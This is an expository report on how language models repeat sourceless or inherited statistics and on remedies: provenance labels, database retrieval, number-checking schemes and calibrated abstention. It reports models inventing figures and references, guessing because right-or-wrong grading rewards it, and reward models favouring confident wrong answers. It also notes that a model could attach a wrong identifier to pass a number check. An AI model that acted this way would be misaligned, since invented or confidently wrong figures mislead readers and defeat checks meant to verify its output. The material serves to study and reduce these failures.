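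Le also let the facts change. When 40% of the people moved between generations and 30% of the text was fresh, the restarting models gave an outdated city for 8% of people and the continuing models for 21%, compared with at most 3% for models trained only on fresh text. Many statistics change every year, so even if every copy is exact, a model can present a figure as current when it is no longer correct.

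### A toy model of copying

Copying might change the number of sourceless statistics, reduce the variety of claims, or cut claims off from their sources. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate these three effects separately.

A simple example starts with 100 texts that each make one claim. In every round, people or models write 100 new texts, and each new text copies its claim from an earlier text picked at random. Under replacement, the new texts copy only from the previous round's 100, which then disappear. Under accumulation, all earlier texts remain, and the new ones can copy from any of them.

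Suppose that 30 of the first 100 texts contain a false figure. If each new text copies one of these 100 at random, it has a 30% chance of repeating a false figure, so the expected number of false texts in the next 100 is also 30. Copying alone therefore keeps the expected share at 30% in every later round, whether new texts are added to the old ones or replace them.

The expected share is an average over many possible histories, and a single history can stray far from it. Let V be the chance that two texts picked at random make different claims, where the same text may come up twice. Two different new texts disagree as often as two random old ones did, but there is a 1 in 100 chance of picking the same text twice. Under replacement, V therefore shrinks by 1% per round:

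V after 100 rounds = V at the start × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 × V at the start

Only about 37% of the original variety is left. If the process continues long enough, all 100 texts will make the same claim, with a 30% chance that it is false.

Under accumulation, each new batch is a smaller share of the data, so it changes the mix less. In round t, V shrinks by a fraction 1/(100(t + 1)²), which is 1/400 in the first round and 1/12,100 in the tenth. After 100 rounds, more than 99% of the variety remains, and the share of false texts has typically moved about 4 percentage points from the original 30%, compared with about 36 points under replacement.

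Accumulation prevents collapse, but it preserves false claims as well as true ones. If the original text contains a statistic with no source, the final text still contains it in about the same proportion.

A larger body of text also slows the loss. With 10,000 texts per round, replacement would leave 99% of the variety after 100 rounds, which agrees with Suresh and colleagues' finding. But under replacement, a claim that appears only once has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the next round, whether there are 100 texts or a million.

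Random copying predicts the loss of rare words well in very simple models, although real models do more than copy at random. Le trained a series of models that predict each word from the two before it on books by Darwin and Melville, and calculated how many rare words random sampling alone would lose. The calculation was never off by more than about three percentage points. It was less accurate for OPT-125m, which kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations instead of the predicted 33%, probably because every generation started from the same pretrained weights.

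Now suppose that copying is imperfect, and that 2% of sourced claims lose their support each time somebody copies them, because the copy changes the number or attaches it to the wrong study. Nobody repairs the damage. Under replacement, every text in round 20 is the product of 20 copies in a row:

sourced share after 20 rounds = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

Under accumulation, the share is about 95%. New texts can copy from old ones, so after 20 rounds the average text is only about 2.6 copies away from an original. In this model, damage depends more on the length of the citation chain than on how much time has passed.

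Accumulation only slows this decline. After 200 rounds, the sourced share is about 91%, compared with 2% under replacement. New measurements can stop the decline. If one text in ten in each round reports a new, sourced figure, the sourced share under replacement settles at about 85% instead of falling towards zero (0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 0.85).

The real web lies between the two cases. Most old pages stay online, so AI text makes up a tenth of all pages but a third of recent ones. If a developer favours recent text, or can train on only a limited amount, new text comes closer to replacing old text in the training data.

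### A preference for precise text

So far we have assumed that every text is equally likely to be copied, but writers and AI systems may prefer sentences with specific numbers. Players in the pricing game chose advisers who gave precise prices. Adding statistics to a page made it more prominent in AI answers in some experiments but not in others.

Suppose that 10 of the first 100 texts state a precise but sourceless figure, and the other 90 make a cautious, sourced statement such as "about a quarter". If writers are 10% more likely to copy a precise text than a cautious one, then under replacement the odds in favour of the sourceless figure grow by 10% per round:

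odds after t rounds = (10 / 90) × 1.1ᵗ

After 20 rounds, about 43% of the texts contain the sourceless figure, and after 100 rounds nearly all of them do. If texts accumulate, the share after 20 rounds is only about 13%, because the cautious texts are still there to copy. In both cases, a preference for precision raises the expected share of sourceless figures even if nobody invents another one.

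The preference for precise text does this damage only because the false claim is more precise than the true one. If the sourced texts gave an exact measured figure, they would benefit equally. Nobody has measured how strong this preference is in writers or training pipelines, so the 10% is only a guess at a small effect.

Developers usually select which synthetic text to keep, and their selection can itself favour some kinds of text. Le tested filters that keep the half of a model's output to which the model assigns the highest probability. After ten generations of OPT-125m, the training text had 5% of its original rare words, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. A filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them in the simple word-based models, but it also kept the errors around them, and the models became worse at predicting human text.

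These filters scored text by its likelihood, not its precision. A likelihood filter would probably favor a widely copied statistic, because text that appears often in the training data gets a high probability, and would discard an unusual measurement.

### Who still measures

In the toy model, fresh measurements arrive at a fixed rate, but people may measure less when they can ask a language model. Le works out what would happen if each person either finds out a fact themselves, giving up a fraction *c* of what a right answer is worth, or asks a language model for free and is right with probability *a*. If a right answer is worth 1, people who find out for themselves end up with 1 − *c*, and people who ask get *a* on average. Whatever people write becomes training text for the next language model.

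While the model is accurate, more people ask it. They then write down what it told them, so the training text contains fewer fresh facts and the next model is less accurate. The balance comes when the two choices pay equally:

a = 1 − c

If finding out reduces a person's payoff by 0.3, the model settles at 70% accuracy, and people are on average no better off than they were without it. That last result holds only if the reduction is the same for everyone; when it differs, people who lose a lot by finding out do gain from the model.

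The outcome improves considerably when answers are easy to check. If people can check the model's answer with an effort of 0.05, and find out when it is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le derived these results mathematically and simulated them, but did not test them with real users or trained models.

Statistics don't fit this scheme well. Hardly anyone can measure what identity theft costs a country, so most people can realistically only trust the model's figure or look for someone else's survey. If the figure has no source, they can search for hours and find nothing.

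## How far keeping track of sources helps

Pretraining usually discards the source of each text, so a model learns how often people state a figure but not how often anyone measured it. Developers can restore some of this information at several stages, from choosing the training text to checking a number just before a reader sees it.

### Choosing the training text

Removing duplicate pages makes a model less likely to repeat a copied figure, but that figure may remain the most likely answer. In the invented example about identity theft, fifty pages gave the cost as $48 billion and ten gave it as $16 billion. Suppose 30 of the fifty pages carried the same press release. Keeping only one of those 30 leaves 21 pages that give $48 billion. The best probability for that figure falls from 0.83 to 21/31, or 0.68, so the model is still more likely to give the guess than the $16 billion figure.

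Deduplication can also cause errors, since a model is more likely to get a fact wrong if the fact appears only once. Miao and Kearns found mixed results with repetition, so the overall effect on accuracy is hard to predict.

A filter that removes model-written text would keep some invented figures out of the next model. It could also help that model remember true facts, since the models in Le's experiments remembered more of them when more of the training text was fresh. It need not discard much human writing, because the detector in the Pew study rarely flagged pages from before ChatGPT. But it would not remove the 80% biodiversity figure, which people were copying twenty years before ChatGPT existed. It would also let through a human analyst's report that quotes one of StateGlobe's invented numbers.

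Developers more often filter for quality. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter as a comparison in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained one model with 1.6 billion weights on ordinary web text and another on the 70% of documents that a classifier rated highest. The filter raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 36.1 to 37.2, and on TruthfulQA, the questions about popular misconceptions, from 35.2 to 37.8. These gains are small, partly because the same classifier had already filtered the text once. A classifier that selects for good writing would probably keep the World Bank and UN reports that spread the biodiversity claim.

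### Labelling text with its origin

A developer can label every document with the site it came from instead of discarding weak sources. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) tested a simple version of this with invented biographies. One eighth of the training text described people the model would later be tested on, and each of their facts appeared 100 times. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, who came up so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them. This extra text reduced how much the model stored about the tested people by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put the same special symbol in front of every biography of the tested people, the reduction was only a factor of two.

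That is a large improvement in factual knowledge, but none of the text was false. The extra biographies differed from the useful ones only in being too rare to learn. In another version, the extra text repeated the biographies of 1,000 people, and it did no damage. A widely copied statistic is more like those 1,000 biographies, because the model learns it easily and nothing leads the model to treat it as junk. The symbol also marked all the useful text and nothing else, whereas a domain name such as wikipedia.org can be attached to both good and bad figures.

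Gao and colleagues tested domain names as source labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its website's domain name. They left the labels out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The labelled model averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for a standard model. A standard model needed 50% more text to match the labelled model's average.

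The tests closest to measuring factual accuracy gave mixed results. The MMLU score barely changed, from 36.1 to 36.3, while the TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2 to 38.5. TruthfulQA is more relevant here because it tests for popular misconceptions, and an inherited figure is one kind. But Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and used about 1,000 questions per test, so the 3.3-point gain could be chance.

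They also replaced the domain names with scrambled codes and concluded that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A model could use these groups to discount a bad website if other text often contradicted it, as in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with aliases. But it would have no such contradictions to learn from when nobody disputes a sourceless statistic.

Labels can also steer a model after training. On one set of common-sense questions, the labelled model scored 54.7 with no label, 60.9 when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6 when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Putting a statistical office's address before a question about unemployment might produce better figures, or it might only make invented ones look more official, as happened when Li and Liu trained a model to write in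 the style of financial summaries.

Training with labels has a drawback when prompts are short. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports experiments on artificial languages in which models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring what kind of text they were reading from a few words. With longer prompts, they did equally well. Questions about statistics are often a single sentence, so this drawback may apply to them.

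### Teaching a model to name its source

A label at the top of a document does not teach a model to cite that document. OLMoTrace searches the training text after the model has answered, so the model does not need to cite anything. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to name the source document.

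The researchers wrote 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and identified each document by a combination of those people's surnames. They trained a small model, TinyLlama, on all the documents, with the identifier after every sentence. They then trained it to answer questions and name the right document, using only half of the collection, and tested it on questions from the other half.

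The model trained with document identifiers answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without them. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the identifiers tied the model's answers more closely to its training text. When its answer was right, its first choice of document was also right 47.3% of the time, so it got both right for about 42% of questions (0.888 × 0.473). The software let it choose only identifiers that existed, so it could name the wrong document but could not invent one.

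Putting the identifier after every sentence also made the training text about 80% longer, and the model needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. With the identifier only at the end of the document, the method worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier, but this makes every answer longer.

The main difficulty in applying the experiment to statistics is that each of its facts appeared in exactly one document, whereas a statistic can appear in many. Researchers found the biodiversity claim in 348 documents, and a model could have accurately cited any of them as making the claim. Khalifa and colleagues propose saving money by labelling only reliable sources, such as Wikipedia. But a model trained that way could have given the wrong release year for the Casio watch and accurately cited Wikipedia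 for it.

### Taking the figure from a database

Copying an official figure from the official table is the surest way to get it right, but giving a model the right document doesn't ensure that it will copy the figure. In the International Monetary Fund paper *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary chatbots often give plausible but incorrect official figures. They asked ChatGPT for the G7 countries' growth rates from 2018 to 2025, as published in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when they repeated the request ten times in one conversation and 17% when they made it in ten separate conversations. In five attempts with the publication loaded, it was right 14% of the time.

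These percentages must be based on something smaller than whole tables, probably single growth rates, because five tables could only give multiples of 20%. Five attempts are also too few to show that loading the document made ChatGPT worse, but they do suggest that loading it was not enough.

The errors are hard to see. The IMF's *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that put a country's debt at 117.1% of its economy. The IMF's database had 123.256% for gross debt and 97.594% for net debt, so the chatbot's number fell between the correct figures for two different measures of debt.

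DataGemma is a pair of methods from Google that take figures from Data Commons, a collection of more than 250 billion data points from census bureaus, UN agencies and similar bodies. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Ask*, illustrate it with the question of whether the world's use of renewables has increased. In the first method, the answer takes shape as follows:

1. The model starts to answer from its weights. Next to each statistic, it also writes a question for the database, such as what share of the world's energy use was renewable in 2000.
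2. Software picks out the variable and the place in that question and finds their codes in Data Commons.
3. The software fits the question into one of a small number of templates, such as "How many XX in YY", and turns it into a database query.
4. Data Commons returns a value and the name of the dataset it came from.
5. The reader sees that value with a footnote. In the published example, renewables provide "over 18.71%" of global energy consumption, up from about 16.87% in 2000.

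The footnotes lead to the Global SDG Database, a much better source than a marketing blog. But the answer uses "now" for the 18.71% figure, which is from 2021 according to its footnote. The answer also includes the claim that wind is the largest source of renewable energy, although hydropower produces far more electricity. The system did not check this claim because it contains no number.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested two versions of the model on 101 questions and compared the model's own figures with those from the database. The table covers only cases in which the database returned a figure:

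| | Model's own figure correct | Database figure correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (366 figures) | 4.9% | 57.7% | 32.5% |
| Larger model (114 figures) | 16.7% | 58.8% | 27.2% |

The improvement is large, but about 40% of the database figures were still not correct answers. Most of these errors occurred because Data Commons returned a related statistic instead of the right one, and the rest because the model had generated the wrong query. In both cases the figure is real, but the answer attaches it to the wrong claim and cites an official source for it.

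The database also left many questions unanswered. The paper's text reports that 23% to 24% of the models' questions to the database got a response, but its tables imply 46% for the smaller model (366 of 793) and 28% for the larger one (114 of 407). Figures were missing most often because Data Commons did not have the data. Its coverage is much better for the United States than for most other countries.

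The second DataGemma method fetches whole tables and gives them to another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which writes the answer. Almost 99% of the figures in these answers matched the tables, compared with 39% accuracy for the 28 figures that Gemini gave without them. However, the method produced an answer with figures from the database for only 24% to 29% of the 101 questions. The 99% also measures only whether figures match the tables, so a number copied correctly from an irrelevant table would count as accurate. Gemini was less reliable when it drew conclusions from the tables, with between 6% and 20% of them wrong. Other conclusions went beyond the data. For example, it took a median age of 35 as a sign of many young professionals and families.

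As a side effect, models trained for the first method seemed to write more statistics than the originals. People who compared the answers seemed to prefer those with statistics. So a system that adds a correct figure to some answers could also encourage a model to state figures that the database can't check.

In StatGPT, the IMF's system, the model only translates a request into a query, and the number comes from the statistical agency's database rather than from the model. Tebrake and colleagues say that users get the exact published figure "every time". But an exact figure can still be the wrong one. If the model writes a query for net debt, a user who wanted gross debt will get the exact figure for net debt. DataGemma's results suggest that choosing the right series is harder than copying the figure.

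These systems are becoming easier to use. Google's *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* presents software that lets AI agents query Data Commons directly, and Moscoe (2026), in *Access public data insights faster*, describes a version that runs on Google's cloud, so developers don't have to run it themselves. In September 2026, 24matins' *Les statistiques de l’ONU se mettent à l’heure de l’IA* reported that the UN was replacing its old statistics portal with one built with Google for both people and AI agents. Today's models probably write better queries than DataGemma did in 2024, but a better query can't retrieve data that nobody has collected. No official table gives the share of salespeople who give up after one follow-up, for example. For such questions, an empty result would be the most useful one, provided the assistant reports that it found nothing instead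 of producing a figure from its weights.

### Checking each number before the reader sees it

A model can retrieve the right figure and still write a different one. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a proposal by World Bank researcher Solatorio (2025), adds a check before the model's output is displayed. The database stores each value with an identifier and its indicator, country, date and unit. The model must tag any number it takes from the database with its identifier. A separate program then looks up the identifier and compares the stored value with the one the model wrote.

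How close they must be depends on a rule that the data provider or the developer chooses. With a rounding rule for d decimal places, the number x in the answer passes against the stored value v if:

round(x, d) = round(v, d)

Solatorio's example is the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024. The database returned 5.69201612823412% and the model wrote 5.69%. The rule in use required an exact match, so the program put a warning beside the number even though it was correctly rounded. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimals would have accepted 5.69%, and one that allowed rounding to whole numbers would have accepted 6%. If the model had written 5.69% without the identifier, the number would have appeared with no mark.

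Because the program adds the mark, a model can't make a number look verified by typing a tick next to it. But the program compares only the numbers, so a model could write that unemployment in the Philippines was 5.69%, attach the identifier for economic growth, and still pass under the two-decimal rule. In Solatorio's own example, the model wrote that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although nothing in the retrieved record indicates that it is a projection.

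Solatorio acknowledges that the method guarantees agreement with a chosen source, "not ultimate truth". If the chosen source were StateGlobe, its invented figures would all get ticks. The method also works only if the model uses the identifiers. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models did so reasonably often, but gives no measured rate. It is also unclear whether readers would be more cautious about an unmarked number, a question Solatorio leaves for later research.

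*Beyond Top-K* (2026), a paper on question answering over documents, uses a simpler check that needs no identifiers. It tests whether every figure in an answer appears somewhere in the text the system retrieved. If Claude had been working from the text of Illingworth and Jack's paper, this check would have caught the 27%. It would miss a number that appears in the text but is misused, such as a dropout rate presented as a study's result.

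Such misuse can be common. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), researchers had models write general statements about tables, using words such as "all" and "not". One Llama model with 8 billion weights got a perfect score for referring only to things in the tables, but only 48.7% of its statements were true of the tables. The two scores can therefore differ greatly, though the size of this gap is weak evidence about current assistants because the model was small and the task was awkward.

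### Whether research tools cite accurately

Research agents and academic search tools, which look up many documents and write a report with citations, can avoid inventing references by not letting the model write them. In one design that Tay describes, every passage in the tool's collection has an identifier, and the model puts only that identifier in its text. Ordinary software checks that the identifier belongs to a passage the tool retrieved, then replaces it with the full reference. Tay cites a 2023 thesis that found no invented references in early academic tools such as Elicit and Scopus AI. The design can't stop a model from misreporting what a real paper found, and readers may be more likely to believe a wrong statistic if its reference is real than if it is invented.

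Chatbots that write out references themselves do much worse. *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots* (Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of ChatGPT and Gemini by asking them for papers on 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine and checking all 1,947 references. The best version, ChatGPT-4.1 with web search, got 51% right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 41%. Most versions had no web search, and those that did were more accurate.

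Many of the references outside the 51% led to real papers but had a wrong author or a wrong digit in the DOI, the code that identifies a paper online. The share of entirely false references ranged from zero to 26%, depending on the chatbot version and the day. The chatbots date from 2024 and 2025 and were asked only for references, so the study is weak evidence about current research agents. It also did not check whether the papers supported any claim.

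Searching the open web adds another problem, because some pages cite works that don't exist. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the nonexistent article credited to Williamson and Piattoeva. ChatGPT answered that the article was real and offered as evidence a page that cited it. A paid version sometimes recognised the fake by finding a social media post about it, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

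### From a citation to a measurement

A citation names the page a model gives as its source for a figure. It does not prove that the page contains the figure, as the World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* points out, and it is even weaker evidence that anybody measured it. This matters a great deal on the open web, where fewer than half of the cited statistics that Trakkr traced led to a study with the same finding. It matters less for an official database, which usually holds the statistical office's own results.

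The biodiversity claim shows how little a matching number can prove, because both of the references that institutions gave for it contain an 80%:

| | The claim | *Encyclopedia of Biodiversity* chapter | World Resources Institute publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 80% | Nearly 80% | Over 80% |
| Share of what | The world's biodiversity | Land ecoregions where Indigenous peoples live | Original forest cover still standing |
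| Where | Indigenous territories worldwide | The whole world | Seven communities in the Philippines |

A program that searched only for the number would have approved the claim twice. It would have needed to compare the other rows to detect that neither source supports the claim.

A proper check would have several parts:

- It would follow each reference until it reached a text that describes how somebody collected the data. Many trails end earlier, at a page with no reference or, as with the MIT report on AI pilots, at a form that readers must fill in.
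- It would compare the quantity, the population and the date as well as the value. The records in Solatorio's system already have fields for most of these, so a program could fill in one record for the answer and another for the source.
- It would find out whether anyone had revised or withdrawn the source. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted articles 30 times each and did not mention a retraction once.
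- It would count separate origins instead of pages. For the biodiversity claim, the 348 documents would count as at most a few possible origins, and none of those identified so far is a measurement of biodiversity. Comparing dates would also expose circles, as it would have for the Casio watch.

An automated version of this check would also make mistakes, and as with human citations, a small risk of error at each step would add up over a long chain. A failed search would be hard to interpret, because the program may have missed a paper behind a paywall or a survey available only in print. DataGemma often matched a question to the wrong data series even within one well-organised database, and web pages are much less organised.

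Some projects have done parts of this work. Trakkr's audit followed links from page to page, but only after the assistants had answered. The researchers who studied claims about physician suicide traced them back using computer-readable records. An assistant with web search could try to trace one figure at a time, although Tay's experience suggests the result would depend on how the user asked.

There is a good case for citations that reach only the first page. Khalifa and colleagues argue that people should be able to verify what a model writes by checking its sources, and a link makes this much easier. A reader can discover within a minute or two that a figure was fabricated or altered because the linked page doesn't contain it. If the figure is there, the reader can check whether the page gives a reference and follow it. Xu and colleagues could not have audited Google's AI Overviews without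 the links in the Overviews, and Trakkr would have had nothing to follow.

But a link helps only if somebody opens it, and it can make an answer more convincing to people who don't. The World Bank warns that people may trust a number because it looks referenced. Checking a number in a chat also tends to help fewer people than checking one in a published article. The researchers who traced the biodiversity claim could publish a comment that warned thousands of readers, whereas someone who finds an unsupported number in a private chat usually warns nobody. An assistant could save each reader work by marking whether the linked page reports a measurement or repeats a figure from elsewhere. It would only have to follow the citations one step past the page it already cites.

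## How far calibration and abstention help

When nobody has measured something, the best answer to a question about it is "I don't know". Language models can give that answer, but as Kalai and colleagues argue, the usual grading encourages them to guess.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 7% chance of getting a percentage right, a guess scores 0.07 points on average. A guess can't score lower than "I don't know", however unlikely it is to be right, so a developer who picks the model with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses.

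Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions allow 5 or 6 points for a fair reply that contains factual errors or inventions, but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user. An invented statistic could therefore outscore an honest "I don't know". Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because these tests still reward guessing when the search finds no answer.

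Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above the stated confidence. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. The guess with a 7% chance of being right now loses about 2.7 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which contradicts its own formula.)

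The same researchers published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. But o4-mini got 76.8% of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer most of the rest. If a correct answer added one point, an error subtracted one and an abstention scored zero, GPT-5-mini would average −0.05 points per question and o4-mini −0.56.

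GPT-5-mini was mostly right to decline to answer. When the researchers told it to guess whenever it was unsure, it answered nearly all the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini did under the same instructions. It answered an extra 61.7% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, about one in eleven of the extra guesses was correct.

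### What raters reward

Post-training, like test scores, can give models an incentive to sound sure. Developers often use a reward model at this stage, a program that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers in their place. If people mark down answers that express doubt, the reward model will learn to do the same.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how one such program scored different wordings. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic statements 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters showed a similar pattern, choosing plain text 9% more often than emphatic text and marking down hedges. By that standard, "27%" is a better answer than either "definitely 27%" or "perhaps 27%". Models with this kind of post-training used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while models without it did the opposite.

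*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models also respond to confidence expressed as a number. When identical responses were given different confidence scores, the models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the response.

A good reward model would rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one last. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Adding a hedge to the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The paper's correction significantly reduced the bias in all of the models.

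These experiments varied how confident an answer sounded, not how specific its figures were. The evidence about specificity is weaker. People who compared DataGemma's answers seemed to prefer those with statistics, and listeners often take a precise number as a sign of expertise. A rater who can't check either answer may well choose "27%" over "some improvement", but a direct test would have to compare answers that differ only in the figure.

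A model's hedges are a poor guide to its mistakes. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so a hedge did carry some information. But 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were wrong. Hedging scored 0.56 as a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The same experiment included questions that lacked some necessary detail, as many questions about statistics do, such as "What share of AI pilots fail?" The models sometimes asked for clarification, but they attempted an answer 471 times, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. They first stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of the 471 answers.

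### Answering twice

A model's uncertainty is often easier to detect by asking it the same question again than by looking for hedges in its answer. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version of this on SimpleQA in February 2026. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise.

The table shows how the check changed the results. The *Nature* article gives the share of correct answers and a score that subtracts one point per error. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, which rounding may shift by about a percentage point.

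| | Correct, normally | Correct, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors from three of the models. It removed only a third of Claude's, but Claude already declined about a third of the questions without it. Every model also lost some correct answers, so adding the check would lower a developer's place in any ranking based on accuracy. When the question stated the penalty for errors, the check improved every model's score. Scores rose slightly even when the penalty was zero, though in that case the second step picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

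Telling a model the penalty is not enough to make it cautious. The researchers also set thresholds of 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at both levels, which is worse than if they had never answered. At the 75% threshold, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of a model's answers were right, even though it had been told when abstaining would score better. All four models now have successors, which may be better at judging when to abstain.

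Models can do much better when a question is plainly unanswerable. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were asked to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" for any they did not know. The models made up answers for between 0.5% and 92% of the species. GPT-5-nano did best, which shows that a model does not have to be large to be cautious. GPT-5 recognised 97.5% of the names as unknown.

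GPT-5 also gave wrong answers to about 44% of the SimpleQA questions. The two tests differ in several ways, including the explicit offer of "NA", but the familiarity circuit may explain part of the gap. An invented Latin name is unfamiliar to the model, while SimpleQA questions, like most questions about statistics, usually concern something real. The low error rate on invented microbes therefore probably underestimates how often a model will make up a statistic.

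### A less exact answer

When a model abstains, the reader also loses any part of the answer that was correct. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) describe asking ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. It answered March 22, 1958, then May 19, 1958, then August 15, 1958. At least two of those dates must be wrong, but the year is right. "1958" would have been a better answer than any of the full dates, and more useful than "I don't know".

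In their method, the model first answers the question several times, with some randomness. A language model then writes the most informative answer consistent with all the attempts, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common. More attempts, or more randomness, tend to make the final answer vaguer and safer.

Yona and colleagues tested this on 12,452 questions, each with a list of acceptable answers from exact to general. For example, a person's birthplace could be Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. Accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for obscure subjects. Part of this gain is automatic, because "England" is easier to get right than "Westcliff-on-Sea". The researchers therefore also scored how informative each correct answer was:

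informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

Here *i* is 1 for the most exact answer, 2 for the next level and so on, and λ sets how quickly the score falls. A wrong answer scores 0. The method balanced accuracy and informativeness better than ordinary answers or methods that could only answer exactly or abstain.

The questions asked for names, places and dates, but the same reasoning applies to a statistic. Suppose a model's knowledge of some percentage amounts to a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 27% with a standard deviation of 6 points. The model's best guess is 27%, but the true value has only about a 7% chance of rounding to 27%, compared with about a 76% chance of lying between 20% and 34%.

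Under the scoring rule with a threshold of 75%, answering "27%" would lose about 2.7 points on average. "Between 20% and 34%" would gain about 0.03, so it is barely worth saying. At a threshold of 90%, the model would have to widen the range to about 17% to 37%. Its knowledge is the same at both thresholds, but the higher one requires a less precise answer.

However, a vaguer answer helps only if someone has measured the quantity. If Claude had replied that Illingworth and Jack's paper found a memory gain of between 20% and 34%, the answer would have been as false as the 27% figure, because the paper did not measure memory. The model would first have to determine whether anyone had measured the quantity, and sampling different numbers does not establish that.

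### Scoring confidence and ranges

A developer can also ask the model for a probability with each answer and reward it for getting the probability right. Tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, measure how accurate such probabilities are. When Kalai and colleagues looked at the results in June 2025, most models had calibration errors above 70%.

One common way to reward honest probabilities is the Brier score. If the model states a confidence *q*, its penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. If the answer really has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is:

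p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The average penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. For the guess of 27%, which has a 7% chance of being right, the average penalty is about 0.75 if the stated confidence is 90% and about 0.07 if it is 7%. When a developer includes this penalty in the post-training reward, the model earns a higher reward on average for reporting its doubt, which it does not under right-or-wrong grading.

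A model can report its confidence accurately and still give a false answer. The *Nature* article points out that a model could answer every question wrongly, say each time that it had 0% confidence, and be perfectly calibrated. Some readers would ignore the warning and use the answer anyway. Stating probabilities can also sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday. The developer would do better to have the assistant leave out a figure that has a 7% chance of being right.

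Ranges suit numbers better. To test whether a model's 90% ranges deserve the name, a developer can ask for ranges on many quantities with known values and count how many contain the true value. If only half do, the ranges are too narrow. Coverage alone is easy to cheat, because a model could answer "between 0% and 100%" nine times out of ten and give an absurd range the tenth time. Statisticians avoid this by penalising width as well. For a 90% range, the standard interval score is:

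penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance from the range to the true value

The distance is zero if the range contains the true value. With the same bell curve as before, a range of 17% to 37% has an average penalty of about 25 points. A range of 25% to 29% looks more expert, but its average penalty is about 65 because the true value usually falls outside it. Training with this score would push a model to give ranges whose width matches its uncertainty.

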